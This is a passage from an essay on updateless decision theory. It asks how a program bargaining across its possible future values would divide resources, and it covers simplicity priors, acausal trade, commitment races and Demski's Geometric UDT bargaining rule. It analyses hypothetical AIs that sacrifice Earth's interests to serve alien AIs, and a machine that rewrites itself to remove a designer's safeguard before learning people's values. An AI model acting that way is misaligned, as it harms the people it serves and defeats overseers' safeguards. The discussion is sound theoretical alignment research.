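| Each acts alone | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Both make lollipops | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Behind the veil of ignorance, a program has an equal chance of becoming either copy. Its expected utility is 10 if it signs a contract to make only lollipops and 5.5 if it doesn't, so it signs. The paperclip self then gives up its only paperclip and gets nothing in return.

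In the two-world lollipop case, each self lost its good in one world but gained more than it lost in the other, so the program could accept the contract without deciding how many lollipops are worth a paperclip. Here there is no world where paperclips are easier to make, so the program must rely on the designer's scale to compare the two goods, and one of the two copies is certain to lose.

Even a large majority can lose in this way. Suppose there are ten copies, each with enough energy to make one paperclip or ten lollipops. Nine want paperclips and one wants lollipops. If each copy acts alone, they make nine paperclips and ten lollipops. Each of the nine paperclip selves counts all nine paperclips, so the average utility is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. If they all make paperclips, the average is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If they all make lollipops, it is 0.1 × 100 = 10. The average is therefore highest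 when all ten make lollipops, although only one of them wants lollipops.

The paperclip self also has less reason to keep this contract than it had in the two-world case, because it gets no paperclips in any world. It can justify keeping the contract only by treating its own values as one more observation to set aside, and the puppy self in Demski's second version is in the same position. Values that take few resources to satisfy are therefore most likely to win outright in the contracts that the losing selves have least reason to keep.

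### How much the cheap values get

So far, all the resources have gone to the values that are easiest to satisfy, but this outcome depends on how quickly each self's utility levels off as it gets more. Suppose several possible selves divide one unit of energy, and all of them care about the result wherever it appears. Self i has probability pᵢ, gets a share xᵢ of the energy and has a yield cᵢ, which measures how much utility it can get from energy.

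If utility is linear, self i's utility is cᵢxᵢ and the program maximises

p₁c₁x₁ + p₂c₂x₂ + … + pₙcₙxₙ

Each extra unit of energy spent on self i adds pᵢcᵢ, however much that self already has. The program therefore gives all the energy to the self with the largest product of probability and yield. In Demski's example the two products are 0.5 × 100 = 50 and 0.5 × 90 = 45, so the first self gets the whole universe even though its yield is only a ninth larger.

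Suppose instead that self i's utility is cᵢ√xᵢ, as it would be if factories became less efficient as they grew. A little extra energy for self i now adds pᵢcᵢ/(2√xᵢ) per unit. At the best split, this must be the same for every self, because otherwise the program could do better by moving energy from one to another. For two selves,

p₁c₁/(2√x₁) = p₂c₂/(2√x₂)

It follows that √x₁/√x₂ = p₁c₁/(p₂c₂), so the shares are proportional to (pc)². At equal odds, yields of 100 and 90 give shares in the ratio 10,000 to 8,100, or about 55% and 45%.

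If self i's utility is log(cᵢxᵢ), it equals log cᵢ + log xᵢ. The first term is the same however the program divides the energy, so the yield cᵢ doesn't affect the best division. Giving self i a little more energy adds pᵢ/xᵢ per unit to expected utility. The best shares equal the probabilities, because this gain is then the same for every self. Every possible self gets some energy, because the logarithm falls without limit as a share approaches zero.

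The table gives the shares at equal odds for these three forms of utility and two others. In the form √(cx), each unit of energy still produces the same number of objects, but each further object adds less utility for the self that wants it. In the form −1/(cx), utility levels off even faster than a logarithm.

| Utility of a self with yield c and share x | Shares are proportional to | Yields of 100 and 90 | Yields of 10 and 1 |
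|---|---|---|---|
| cx | (the largest pc takes all) | 100% and 0% | 100% and 0% |
| c√x | (pc)² | 55% and 45% | 99% and 1% |
| √(cx) | p²c | 53% and 47% | 91% and 9% |
| log(cx) | p | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| −1/(cx) | √(p/c) | 49% and 51% | 24% and 76% |

The bias reverses in the bottom row. If having very few objects is bad enough, the program gives more energy to the self whose objects take more energy to make, because that self would otherwise be much worse off. Rawls's rule is the extreme case. With yields of 10 and 1, it gives the lollipop self one-eleventh of the energy and the paperclip self ten-elevenths, so that each has the same number of objects.

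The selves may also differ in how quickly their utilities level off. Suppose there are 100 units of energy, each unit makes one lollipop or one paperclip, and the two selves are equally likely. The lollipop self's utility is the number of lollipops. The paperclip self cares mostly about its first few paperclips, so its utility is the natural logarithm of their number. Once there are x paperclips, an extra unit of energy adds 0.5 to expected utility if spent on lollipops and about 0.5/x if spent on paperclips, so the program makes 99 lollipops and one paperclip. With 1,000 units, it makes 999 lollipops and still only one paperclip. In everyday language, we might call the paperclip self's values cheap to satisfy, because a few paperclips leave it nearly content, but the contract gives almost all the energy to the lollipop self.

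All these results depend on the scale of the utilities. If we multiply puppy utility by 10/9, puppies and rainbows are both worth 100, and all four policies in Demski's nosy version tie. If we multiply it by a larger factor, the best policy is to make puppies everywhere. Range normalisation also produces a tie, because a universe full of puppies then counts as much as a universe full of rainbows, however hard puppies are to make.

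If utility is logarithmic, yield doesn't affect a self's share, but scale still does. Multiplying one self's logarithmic utility by k makes its share proportional to pk. The number of paperclips that a unit of energy makes is a physical fact, but the utility of a paperclip compared with a lollipop is not. We therefore have to choose a scale before we can say which self's values are easier to satisfy, and a different scale can reverse the answer.

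### Is favouring cheap values a mistake?

One commenter objected that Ngo's agent would give too much weight to worlds where it wants things that are easy to get. He argued that if an agent treats its utility as an unknown quantity to maximise, the things it cares about, such as dogs or apples, become only a means of getting more of that quantity.

The formulas for dividing energy show how bad such a mugging can get. Suppose a program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wanting specks of dust and otherwise wants lollipops. One unit of energy makes a million specks or ten lollipops. With linear utility, the product of probability and yield is 1,000 for dust and 9.99 for lollipops, so the program makes only dust. If utility is the square root of the number of objects, dust gets about 9% of the energy. If utility is logarithmic, dust gets 0.1%, which matches its probability. The mugging is therefore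 severe only for agents whose utility keeps rising steeply as they get more.

Ngo replied that the agent's getting mugged sometimes is not a good argument against his proposal, and that it doesn't follow that the agent gets mugged everywhere. He regarded his lollipop case as basically the same as such a mugging, but each self in that case gets more of its own good on average, whereas the lollipop self in the dust example loses its lollipops. Ngo's defence works for exchanges that benefit both selves but doesn't answer the dust example. His refusal to hand everything to a pain-maximiser also suggests that he wouldn't accept every transfer that increases the sum.

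The commenter answered that there is no sharp line between muggings that seem good and those that seem bad. People feel uneasy about accepting them all, perhaps because they dislike risk, and he took this as a sign that the framework leaves out something they want. But there is a fairly clear line between contracts under which every self expects more of its own good and contracts that sacrifice one self to another. An agent that only maximises the weighted sum has no reason to respect that line, so his complaint still applies to such an agent.

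A commenter under *Geometric UDT* took the opposite view, that the machine should always make rainbows. The commenter reasoned that if both sets of values give equal weight to both worlds, there is no point in finding out which world is actual, and the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make.

Demski replied that the answer depends on what the 50–50 split between puppies and rainbows represents. If it is a settled mixture of preferences, like that of the woman who likes opera and football equally, he agrees that the machine should make rainbows.

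The split could also represent people's credence, or degree of belief, about what they truly value. Making rainbows everywhere would be a catastrophe if they turn out to value puppies. Demski stresses that this is avoidable, since the machine could easily have found out what they value.

The commenter doubted that the second reading helps if the values are also nosy. The arithmetic supports this doubt, because always making rainbows scores 100 and matching the world scores 95 on either reading. In a draft he left beneath his reply, Demski seemed to grant that the expected-utility case for making the machine learn human values assumes those values aren't nosy.

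He then attributed the disagreement to a different question, whether you should always maximise your own explicit estimate of expected utility. One side thinks you should. Demski would sometimes choose an action that he knows is better by his true values, even though he doesn't know what those values are. He compares this to frequentist statistics, which looks for methods that perform well whatever the true quantity is. He thinks the machine should follow his proposed bargaining rule because you know it is better by your true values "whatever they are".

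This claim is too strong as an argument against making rainbows everywhere. If people's true values are nosy rainbow values, rainbows everywhere gives them 200 and matching the world gives them only 100. No policy in the example is best whatever the true values are. Matching guarantees people at least 90 if they value puppies and 100 if they value rainbows, whereas rainbows everywhere could leave them with nothing. The question is whether that guarantee is worth giving up 5 units of expected utility.

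It wouldn't be reasonable for an agent with one utility function to want a floor. The usual method of measuring utility already accounts for the agent's attitude to risk, because it builds the scale from gambles the agent would accept. If the farmer dreads losing her crop, that outcome gets a very low number, and she has no reason to add a further penalty for risk. But the 100 and the 90 in Demski's example belong to two different utility functions. They didn't come from anybody's choices between gambles on being a rainbow-lover surrounded by rainbows and being a puppy-lover surrounded by puppies. Unless somebody has extended preferences of the kind Harsanyi needed, the numbers don't reflect how bad it would be to risk giving people a universe full of the wrong thing. The commenter's arithmetic is correct, but the usual reason for relying on it doesn't apply here, so I think it is reasonable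 to want a floor.

Neither of Demski's readings describes the program waiting for its coin toss, which has no values yet. A lopsided contract therefore can't be a catastrophe for the program itself, and any loss falls on the self that the coin creates. When a program becomes two copies, the loss is certain, because a paperclip self will exist and will get nothing. A program that signs must therefore be willing to sacrifice one of its successors for the other, and it can't tell from the average of 10 whether it should be.

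## Would the contract favour simple utility functions?

A contract that favours values requiring few resources to satisfy doesn't have to favour simple ones. "As much gold as possible" takes only a few words to state, but gold is expensive. Somebody who wants copies of one particular page of random digits has complicated values, because any description has to list every digit, but printing the copies takes few resources.

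Simplicity might still help a possible self in other ways. The program's prior might give more weight to values with short descriptions. Other agents might find simple values easier to identify and therefore easier to serve. Many possible selves might also share the same simple values, and their probabilities would add together.

### A prior that favours short descriptions

The best-known prior of this kind comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) explains how it turns the old advice to prefer simpler hypotheses into a formula. We write each hypothesis as a computer program, and a program that is K bits (binary digits) long gets a weight of 2 to the power −K, so every extra bit halves the weight.

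If we apply this rule to values, a utility function with a 10-bit description gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description gets 1/1,048,576. If lollipop values take 10 bits to describe and paperclip values take 20, the lollipop self has 1,024 times the weight of the paperclip self. With linear utility, the agent makes paperclips under the contract only if a unit of energy brings the paperclip self more than 1,024 times as much utility as it brings the lollipop self. With logarithmic utility, each self's share of the energy equals its probability, so the lollipop self gets 99.9%.

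The penalty for length can also be gentler. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) considers weights of 2 to the power −λK, where λ is a constant, as an alternative to weighting all utility functions equally. The ratio between our two selves is 1,024 to 1 if λ is 1, but only 2 to 1 if λ is 0.1. Facts about lollipops or paperclips don't determine which λ the program should use.

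That paper uses the weights to judge whether a system is pursuing a goal at all. Oesterheld (2015) has a similar purpose in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*. He imagines finding a strange object in a simulated world and asking what goal it has. He gives each candidate goal a prior probability, for which he suggests Solomonoff's rule. A goal then becomes more probable if the object is unusually good at achieving it. He accepts that the prior is ultimately subjective.

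In both cases, an observer is trying to explain something's behaviour, so it makes sense to prefer simple explanations. The program behind the veil must instead predict which values it will have, and it may know how they will come about. If the designer is going to toss a fair coin to choose between lollipop values and paperclip values, each has a probability of one half, even if one takes 10 bits to describe and the other 10 million.

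Knowing how values come about can also give a reason to favour simple ones. Oesterheld, in *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, expects a superintelligent AI's values to depend on what its makers want and what they can install. Evolved creatures tend to have complicated values. If those are too hard to install, many machines may end up with a simple approximation, or with instructions for learning the complicated values. Suppose a designer has a 30% chance of installing her own complicated values and will otherwise fall back on a simple substitute. The program should then give the simple values 70% of the weight. This advantage is much smaller than the one the 2-to-the-minus-K rule would give them, and it depends on the designer's skill.

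A program with no such information might still fall back on the rule, but a short description can contain an enormous multiplier. Suppose the instruction "multiply by 10 to the power 100" adds 50 bits to a description. Those bits divide the weight by only about 10 to the power 15, so the description with the biggest multiplier would dominate the weighted sum. Oesterheld suggests that utilities between 0 and 1 may be especially suitable because they avoid infinite utilities and allow normalisation. That would prevent the problem with multipliers, but it brings back the difficulties with range normalisation.

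Opposite values cause a stranger problem. "As few lollipops as possible" is about as short as "as many lollipops as possible". If the two descriptions have the same length and the utilities have the same scale, they cancel out, and the program has no reason to make or avoid making lollipops. If the negative version takes one more bit, it gets half the weight, and half of the original lollipop utility remains. The contract would then depend on how many bits it takes to express "not" in a programming language.

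*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves a related result about learning people's values from their behaviour. Someone who keeps buying lollipops may like them and be good at getting what she likes, or she may hate them and reliably do the opposite of what would suit her. Both accounts predict the same purchases and are similarly complex, so a preference for simplicity can't rule out the second, even though it gets her values exactly backwards if the first is true. A machine that learns its values by watching humans therefore also needs an assumption about how rational they are.

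### Simple in which language?

So far the lollipop self has needed 10 bits and the paperclip self 20, but these lengths depend on the programming language. The lollipop self has the shorter description in a language with a built-in word for "lollipop" and none for "paperclip". With the opposite vocabulary, the lengths could be 20 and 10, and the lollipop self's advantage of 1,024 to 1 would become a disadvantage of 1 to 1,024.

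Neth illustrates this with strings of digits. After ten zeros, most of us expect another zero, and in an ordinary programming language "print zeros for ever" is a shorter program than "print ten zeros, then ones". But somebody could design a language in which the second program is shorter, and a prior based on that language would favour a switch to ones.

Any general-purpose programming language can run programs written in any other with the help of a translator, so switching languages changes the length of a description by no more than the length of the translator. A very short translator keeps the change in weights small, but one of only 100 bits allows weights to change by a factor of up to 2^100.

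A better reply from defenders of Solomonoff's approach is that priors in different languages converge as data come in. Neth argues that this reply conflicts with another one they need. Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior, so its defenders point to computable approximations, but those don't always converge. For possible selves, the reply has a more basic problem, which is that the program chooses its contract before it has any data about its values. An updateless agent also goes on using the same prior afterwards, so later data never remove the effect of its first choice of language.

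The choice of language also seems more dangerous for agents that act than for ones that only predict. A predictor sees what comes next whatever it predicted, so it can learn from its mistakes. An agent whose prior wrongly gives some action a high probability of disaster may never try the action, and so never discover the error. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with a Solomonoff-style prior. They find that an unlucky or malicious choice of language can make it misbehave drastically.

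The program could require a natural language, perhaps by testing whether a short program can translate the language into some standard one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this only moves the problem, because somebody then has to choose the standard language. A designer who likes paperclips could choose one in which a utility function that counts paperclips is simple.

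### Values that strangers can work out

Suppose the program has no simplicity prior, but hopes that distant agents will serve its values in return for help with theirs. They first have to work out what its values are. In his LessWrong post *Acausal trade: different utilities, different trades* (2017), Armstrong argues that simple utilities are easier to figure out, and therefore easier to maximise. He expects simple preferences to occur to many distant agents, even if they start from different priors or draw different conclusions from the fact that they exist.

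Armstrong lists utilities whose existence is easy to deduce alongside simple ones, but a utility can be easy to deduce without being simple. A full description of parental love might be very long, but an outsider could guess that many evolved creatures have something like it, because creatures that neglected helpless young would leave few descendants.

Theorists disagree about how far this kind of guessing can go. In one forum discussion, a participant suggested that an AI could estimate what kinds of planet exist, how life might evolve there and what goals the inhabitants' machines would have. Another replied that evolution can produce almost any goal, citing Fisherian runaway, in which a trait and a mating preference for it reinforce each other until both become extreme. He conceded that no such process would produce a goal of immediate self-annihilation, so some guesses are safer than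 others. But he doubted that anyone could use reasoning alone to deduce alien goals precisely enough to act on them.

A distant agent may also know exactly what you want but be unable to help. Armstrong imagines a simple utility function that counts the named nodes in a network where every node knows the name of every other node. Suppose your network has ten nodes, and an agent in an unreachable part of the universe builds a thousand more for you. The new nodes and your ten don't know each other's names, so your network still has ten nodes. Only someone who can reach your network can make it bigger, so this utility function is useless for acausal trade despite being simple.

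The length of a definition also doesn't explain Armstrong's contrast between total and average utilities, since the two are about equally easy to define. Armstrong considers total utilities particularly easy to trade with and average ones almost impossible, because extra copies of the desired object can lower the average. Suppose you have made one lollipop of quality 10, and a distant agent makes nine of quality 5 for you. Total quality rises from 10 to 55, but average quality falls from 10 to 5.5. Someone who wants a high average may do best if only one agent works on it.

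Utility functions that average over objects are easier to trade with when the universe already contains many of those objects. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a similar result for views about the value of populations. When enough people exist whom your choice can't affect, ranking worlds by average welfare is approximately the same as ranking them by the sum of the differences between each new life's welfare and the existing average. If 1,000 lollipops of average quality 5 already exist, adding one of quality 8 raises the average by about 0.003, and adding nine more raises it by about another 0.027. Each lollipop's contribution is almost independent of the others, as Treutlein assumes in his model of distant cooperation. His assumption fails for someone who cares about the average over a small population.

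However, the self that cares about average quality gains very little, while the same nine lollipops raise total quality by 72. If the program added up these raw figures, the gain in average quality would barely affect its choice, so the self that cares about the average would still depend on how the program scales each utility function.

Utilities with diminishing returns fall between the two. Armstrong's example is a utility that counts unique, flourishing humans, so identical copies add little. Such utilities are also sensitive to uncertainty about how many agents will help. If you want as many lollipops as possible, a 1% chance that a hundred agents will each make you one is as good as one lollipop for certain. If your utility is the square root of the number of lollipops, the gamble is worth 0.01 × √100 = 0.1 and the certain lollipop is worth 1.

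The program waiting for its coin toss has both utility functions in its own code, so it doesn't need to discover them. But L. A. Paul's would-be parent can't list all the values she might come to have, and neither can a program that will learn its values from experience. An agent with limited time might consider values with short descriptions first and never get to those with long ones. This would favour simple values only because the agent ran out of time. The agent could compensate by reserving some weight for values it hasn't thought of yet.

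### Values that many selves share

Popularity works differently because it doesn't depend on what the values are. If three possible selves each have a 20% chance of existing and all want lollipops, lollipop values have 60% of the weight, however long their description. Armstrong similarly observes that when agents that already exist trade with each other, a utility shared by many of them has more agents willing to offer something in return for help with it.

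Popularity matters more in that kind of trade than it does behind the veil. Armstrong shows why with two agents that can each give the other x units of utility by losing x²/2 units of their own. Suppose each agent exists with probability q, independently of the other. An agent that knows it exists will give until the next unit would lose it q, because the other agent has only a probability q of existing and giving something back. It therefore gives q units, loses q²/2, expects q² in return, and has an expected net gain of q²/2. This gain is 1/2 when q is 1, but only 1/8 when q is 1/2. Armstrong calls this a double decrease, since the partner is less likely to exist and also gives less.

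Armstrong's waiting souls, who bargain before either agent exists, avoid this. He prefers to weight each utility by its owner's probability of existing, because under equal weights, which he considers first, an agent would keep its full weight even as its probability shrank towards zero. The two probabilities in our example are equal, so each agent gives a full unit whatever q is. If they care about what happens even in worlds where they don't exist, each soul expects to receive q and give up q/2, for a gain of q/2, so halving q now halves the gain.

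The waiting souls' deal therefore benefits rare values more, but the agents who turn out to exist must give up more. If q is 0.4, an existing agent gives up 1/2 and expects only 0.4 in return, so it would prefer the smaller trade.

Popular values can be complex, though they may have simple parts. In Armstrong's example, one agent likes staples, another likes green objects, and both are happy with green staples. There are 1,024 times as many 20-bit strings as 10-bit strings. If the same proportion of each describe utility functions, the possible selves with 20-bit descriptions have as much total weight as those with 10-bit descriptions, even under the 2-to-the-minus-K rule. The 20-bit selves may disagree about nearly everything, but if most of them like green things, that is a good reason for the contract to call for making things green.

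A small benefit to many agents can also outweigh a much larger benefit to one. In a forum discussion of updateless AIs, one participant imagined one AI on Earth and about a million on an alien planet. They all have the same utility function, under which each AI maximises the welfare of the creatures in the world it comes from. One policy creates a utopia for the aliens, worth 1 to the AIs there and nothing to the AI on Earth. If the AIs reject that policy, the AI on Earth builds a utopia worth 10 and those on the alien planet get nothing.

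| Policy | On the alien planet (999,999 in a million) | On Earth (1 in a million) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the aliens | 1 | 0 | about 1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 10 | 0.00001 |

An AI that doesn't yet know where it is will choose to serve the aliens. It will keep to that policy when it finds itself on Earth, and the participant warned that this could kill us. Simplicity doesn't affect the result, because every AI has the same utility function with the same description. The result depends only on the number of alien AIs, and it would be the same if there were only eleven of them.

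The result depends on treating each AI as a separate possibility for who is choosing. If the prior gave each planet half the weight, serving the aliens would be worth 0.5 and refusing would be worth 5. Counting by AIs also has the odd consequence that building more of the alien machines, which all want the same utopia, would increase the utopia's weight without making it any better for the aliens.

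Another participant replied that he could understand such a prior only as part of the AI's utility function. If the prior gives the alien planet a million times the weight, the AI cares a million times as much about that planet and wants to serve the aliens. On this view, the fault lies in the utility function, not in updateless reasoning. The first participant objected that the utility function was fixed and that the factor of a million came from the probabilities. But when pressed, he agreed that setting the prior probability of a world is pretty much the same as deciding how hard to work for it.

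The reply is right about behaviour, since a policy reflects only the combined effect of probability and scale. But the first participant had a practical reason to worry about changing the prior. If a designer makes the AI certain that it will be on Earth, this unreasonable belief might lead it to reason badly about other things. The designer can avoid this by changing the scale instead. If the AI multiplies utility on Earth by more than about 100,000, it will refuse to serve the aliens while keeping accurate beliefs about where it might be. Alien designers can do the same for their own planet.

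### Who chooses the prior?

If every designer can choose the weights, agents from different places will reason from different priors, which can leave them all worse off. Treutlein shows that cooperating agents must all maximise the same weighted sum to reach an outcome where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Suppose one factory can make three lollipops or two paperclips, and a distant factory can make two lollipops or three paperclips. If both owners value the goods equally, together they make three of each. If the first owner counts paperclips double and the second counts lollipops double, each makes the good their factory is worse at, and together they make only two of each. Treutlein's model assumes a common prior, and he leaves the case without one to future work.

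Ngo also arrives at a shared prior, but by asking how a group of ideal agents could merge into one. He makes five proposals, and each one after the first answers an objection to the one before. The first is cousin_it's weighted sum, except that the agents set the weights by bargaining.

The objection is that fixed weights waste opportunities when the members have different beliefs. Suppose two members have 100 units of energy to share, and one is 90% sure that a coin will land heads while the other is 90% sure of tails. An equal split gives each of them 50, but if they agree that whoever is right takes everything, each expects 90. Ngo's second proposal therefore lets the weights change over time, so that members who predict the future more accurately gain influence.

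This still misses gains from acausal trade like those in the lollipop case. An agent that only rewards good predictions has no reason to keep such a bargain once it knows which universe it is in. The third proposal also requires each member to honour the commitments that earlier versions of itself would have made. A version counts as "earlier" if it had worked out less, regardless of when it existed.

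Ngo objects that the third proposal invites a commitment race, in which each agent tries to commit before the others do. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver now has to swerve. If both do it, they crash. Agents that predict each other can race this way without meeting, since the one that thinks less before committing leaves the other to adapt.

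Such a race can end badly even if everyone means to be fair. A forum post on the subject imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. They meet years later, find that each counts as a bully by the other's standard, and go to war. Going updateless early carries a similar risk, because the agent in effect makes many commitments at once, before it has thought much about any of them.

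Under Ngo's fourth proposal, the members must also honour the commitments they would have made behind the veil of ignorance. Nobody in that position would want a destructive race, since they could turn out to be one of its victims. But if the agents set aside their values, their beliefs and their place in the world, everything depends on the prior. Ngo asks how an agent that knows none of these things could know its prior.

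Ngo's fifth proposal is to choose the prior for its usefulness. A commitment behind the veil helps only if other agents find it credible. The agents should therefore use what he calls a Schelling prior, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating by picking the option that stands out. It should be a prior that nobody could have rigged in their own favour and that many kinds of agent can easily reason about. He admits that the resulting agent couldn't carry out the necessary computations.

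One commenter couldn't see how the fifth proposal answered the objection to the fourth, and the doubt seems justified. An agent needs beliefs about which other agents exist and how they think to tell which prior will make cooperation easiest, but it set those beliefs aside when it went behind the veil. It could keep just enough knowledge to judge what other agents would find natural, but someone would then have to specify how much knowledge that is.

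*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* later applied a related idea to ethics. Its question is what moral verdicts a very diverse population of intelligent beings would converge on if each were trying to give the same answer as the rest. The beings may use what they know about the pressures that shape successful civilisations. This is more information than Ngo's veil allows, and it makes agreement more plausible but also tilts the verdicts towards the values of civilisations that survive and grow.

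A shared prior would probably be simple, because many different agents have to find it, but a simple prior needn't favour simple values. "Give every utility function on this list the same weight" is a very simple rule that ignores description length. It fails only if the list is infinite, since infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1. At most 1,000 utility functions can each have a probability of at least one in a thousand, so any function with a longer description than all of those must have a probability below one in a thousand. Every prior over infinitely many utility functions therefore penalises length eventually, but it doesn't have to prefer a 10-bit function to a 20-bit one.

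### A race to choose the prior

Another commenter argued that the veil doesn't end commitment races. Suppose that most minds find five different priors equally natural. Under the third, agent A does slightly better and agent B slightly worse. If A expects the others to give way, it has a reason to commit very early to only the third prior. Ngo's fifth proposal works only if one prior clearly stands out, but simplicity depends on the choice of language, which suggests that several would compete.

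The commenter also doubted that agents behind the veil would renounce aggression. If a powerful agent would gain 100 by threatening a weak one, and the weak one would lose 10, an agent with an even chance of being either expects to gain 45 from a policy of making threats. Ngo replied that this seems like the optimal outcome, because the gains exceed the losses.

The commenter answered with the example of an agent whose utility grows exponentially with the number of paperclips. If n paperclips are worth 2 to the power n, thirty of them are worth more than a billion. The commenter wanted happy people, and his own utility grew at most in proportion to their number. He did not accept that he should therefore turn everything he owned into paperclips. This is the problem of the big multiplier again. "Two to the power n" is hardly longer than "n", so a preference for short descriptions does not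 protect against it. Limiting the range of utilities would help, but an aggressive agent has strong reason to oppose that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised timeless decision theory, a forerunner of the updateless theory, thinks that sensible agents can refuse to race. Suppose he and another player must divide $10, and the other player threatens to leave both with nothing unless he gets $6. Yudkowsky considers $5 fair, so he would agree with a probability slightly below five-sixths. If he agrees 80% of the time, the other player expects 0.8 × $6 = $4.80, which is less than the $5 he would have got by making a fair demand. The refusals also cost Yudkowsky money, since he expects $3.20 instead of the $4 he would have got by giving in.

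His method deters anyone who makes threats for profit and notices that the threats are unprofitable. It can't stop a player who committed to $6 before finding out how others would respond, and who won't reconsider for fear of losing bargaining power. Wei Dai was less confident than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he didn't know how to turn the answer for this one game into a general decision theory.

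One prior and one policy cover all the possible selves of a single program, so those selves don't have to race each other to set the prior. A race becomes possible when the contract is meant to include selves that develop from other programs, because each program's designer then has a reason to announce a prior early and call it the natural one.

If a program knows which values it might have and how likely each is, the length of their descriptions shouldn't affect the contract. More popular values should get more weight, in proportion to their probability, provided the program has a defensible way of counting selves. Simple values deserve extra weight if they are easier to install or more common among existing minds, which somebody could investigate. The argument that simple values are easier to discover is sound for trade with strangers, as long as the strangers can promote those values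 as well as guess them. The 2-to-the-minus-K rule is the weakest argument for favouring simple values. A program that knew nothing about the origin of its values might adopt it, but would also need an agreed language and a limit on the range of utilities, which the rule doesn't provide.

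## Can the contract protect values that would otherwise lose everything?

When a contract leaves one self with nothing, it is because the program adds up the utilities, weighted by its prior, and keeps to the result. Theorists have suggested two remedies that would avoid this without giving up updateless choice entirely. An agent could learn its values in the usual updateful way and stay updateless about everything else. Or it could replace the sum with a rule that guarantees something to every set of values it might have.

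### Updating on values only

The first idea came up in the forum discussion about an AI on Earth and its million counterparts on an alien planet. They all have the same utility function, which is to serve the world they come from. One participant suggested that such an AI should update on any information that clarifies what its utility function means, including which planet counts as its own. The AI on Earth would then care only about Earth and have no reason to serve the aliens. He compared this to children absorbing values from the people around them. Adults don't keep serving all the values they might have absorbed elsewhere, including ones they now consider bad, even if they are updateless in other ways.

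In Demski's example with nosy values, a machine like this would make puppies once it saw that people value puppies. It would still pay Omega in counterfactual mugging, because the result of a coin flip is not evidence about its values.

A commenter under *Geometric UDT* proposed a similar "cheap fix", in which the designer tells the machine to match the values it observes around it and not to promote those values everywhere. This treats every set of values as local, so it misrepresents people whose values are nosy. Somebody who opposes torture in every world might want the machine to give up a little here to prevent a great deal of torture elsewhere, but this machine would not make that trade.

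The participant who suggested updating on values saw several problems with it himself. The AI on Earth might be backing out of a bargain that would have benefited people on Earth on average. A program can also predict such losses, which gives it a reason to change itself before it learns its values. Demski's machine needs up to three seconds to find out what people want. Until then, its expected utility is 95 if it will update on values and 100 if it rewrites itself to make rainbows everywhere. Unless the designer prevents it, the machine will therefore remove the safeguard before it finds out what people want.

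The proposal also needs a clear line between facts about values and facts about the world. Suppose the AI stops serving the aliens when it sees that it is on Earth. We could describe this as a change in its utility function, which now ignores the alien planet, or as a change in its probabilities, which now rule that planet out. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, so "update on your values but not on your location" is not yet a definite instruction. Demski writes in a related comment that probabilities in updateless theory feel to him like a "caring measure", meaning how much the agent cares about each possible branch.

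The participant found it strange that, as a consequence, skill at specifying a goal should improve a designer's bargaining position. A designer who can write "Earth" into the utility function at the start doesn't have to share with the aliens, but one who can only write "the planet I'm on" does.

Another participant described how an agent might mistake an ordinary fact about the world for a fact about its values. In his version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000 in one box and $10 in another if it predicts that the agent will take only one box. Otherwise it leaves both empty. The first box is transparent, and the agent sees $1,000 in it. The agent might reason that "Earth" must be a place where both boxes contain money, and that because it cares only about Earth, it should take both. But a predictor that foresees this reasoning leaves both boxes empty, so agents who reason this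 way get nothing.

The first participant replied that the AI could ask whether people on Earth regard the people in the predictor's simulation as the same as themselves, and stay updateless if they do. He admitted that this might be vacuous, because it leaves the problem to human intuitions about decision theory.

His better answer to the complaint about lost trade was that the selves can still bargain later. The two-world lollipop case supports him. A paperclip self that knows its values but remains updateless about which world it is in still expects 10 paperclips under the contract and 5.5 without it. But waiting makes agreement harder. While the program could still become either self, a single decision settles what both will do. Once the selves have different values, each must know that it shares enough reasoning with the other for their decisions to be correlated. He concluded that choosing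 whether to update is partly choosing how much bargaining to postpone.

One advantage of late bargaining is that it protects the values in danger. A self that already wants paperclips will agree only to deals it expects to bring it more paperclips, so it would never accept a contract to make lollipops everywhere. Demski's proposal builds the same protection into a policy the machine chooses in advance.

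### A bargain that starts from the updateful policy

*Geometric UDT* treats each hypothesis about people's values as a party to a negotiation and applies the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies the parties' gains over a disagreement point. For possible selves, it was unclear what that point should be. Demski uses whatever an updateful machine would have done. Let Hᵢ be the hypothesis that people have the i-th set of values on the list, and let β be the updateful machine's policy. E(u | Hᵢ, π) is the expected utility of a policy π if Hᵢ is true. The machine chooses the policy π that maximises

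[E(u | H₁, π) − E(u | H₁, β)] × [E(u | H₂, π) − E(u | H₂, β)] × …

with one factor for each hypothesis. In the nosy version of puppies and rainbows, an updateful machine would make rainbows in rainbow world and puppies in puppy world. This is worth 100 if people value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies, so the gains are as follows:

| Policy | Gain if people value rainbows | Gain if people value puppies | Product |
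|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 − 100 = −100 | 180 − 90 = 90 | −9,000 |
| Always make rainbows | 200 − 100 = 100 | 0 − 90 = −90 | −9,000 |
| Puppies in rainbow world, rainbows in puppy world | 100 − 100 = 0 | 90 − 90 = 0 | 0 |
| Rainbows in rainbow world, puppies in puppy world | 100 − 100 = 0 | 90 − 90 = 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is the updateful machine's own policy, so its gains are zero by definition. No other policy has a higher product. Mixtures don't help either, because each extra rainbow in either world means nine-tenths of a puppy fewer, and any gain for one set of values is a loss for the other. If the machine breaks ties in favour of the updateful policy, people get what they value in each world. The tie-break is necessary because the rule otherwise ranks giving people the right thing and giving them the wrong thing equally.

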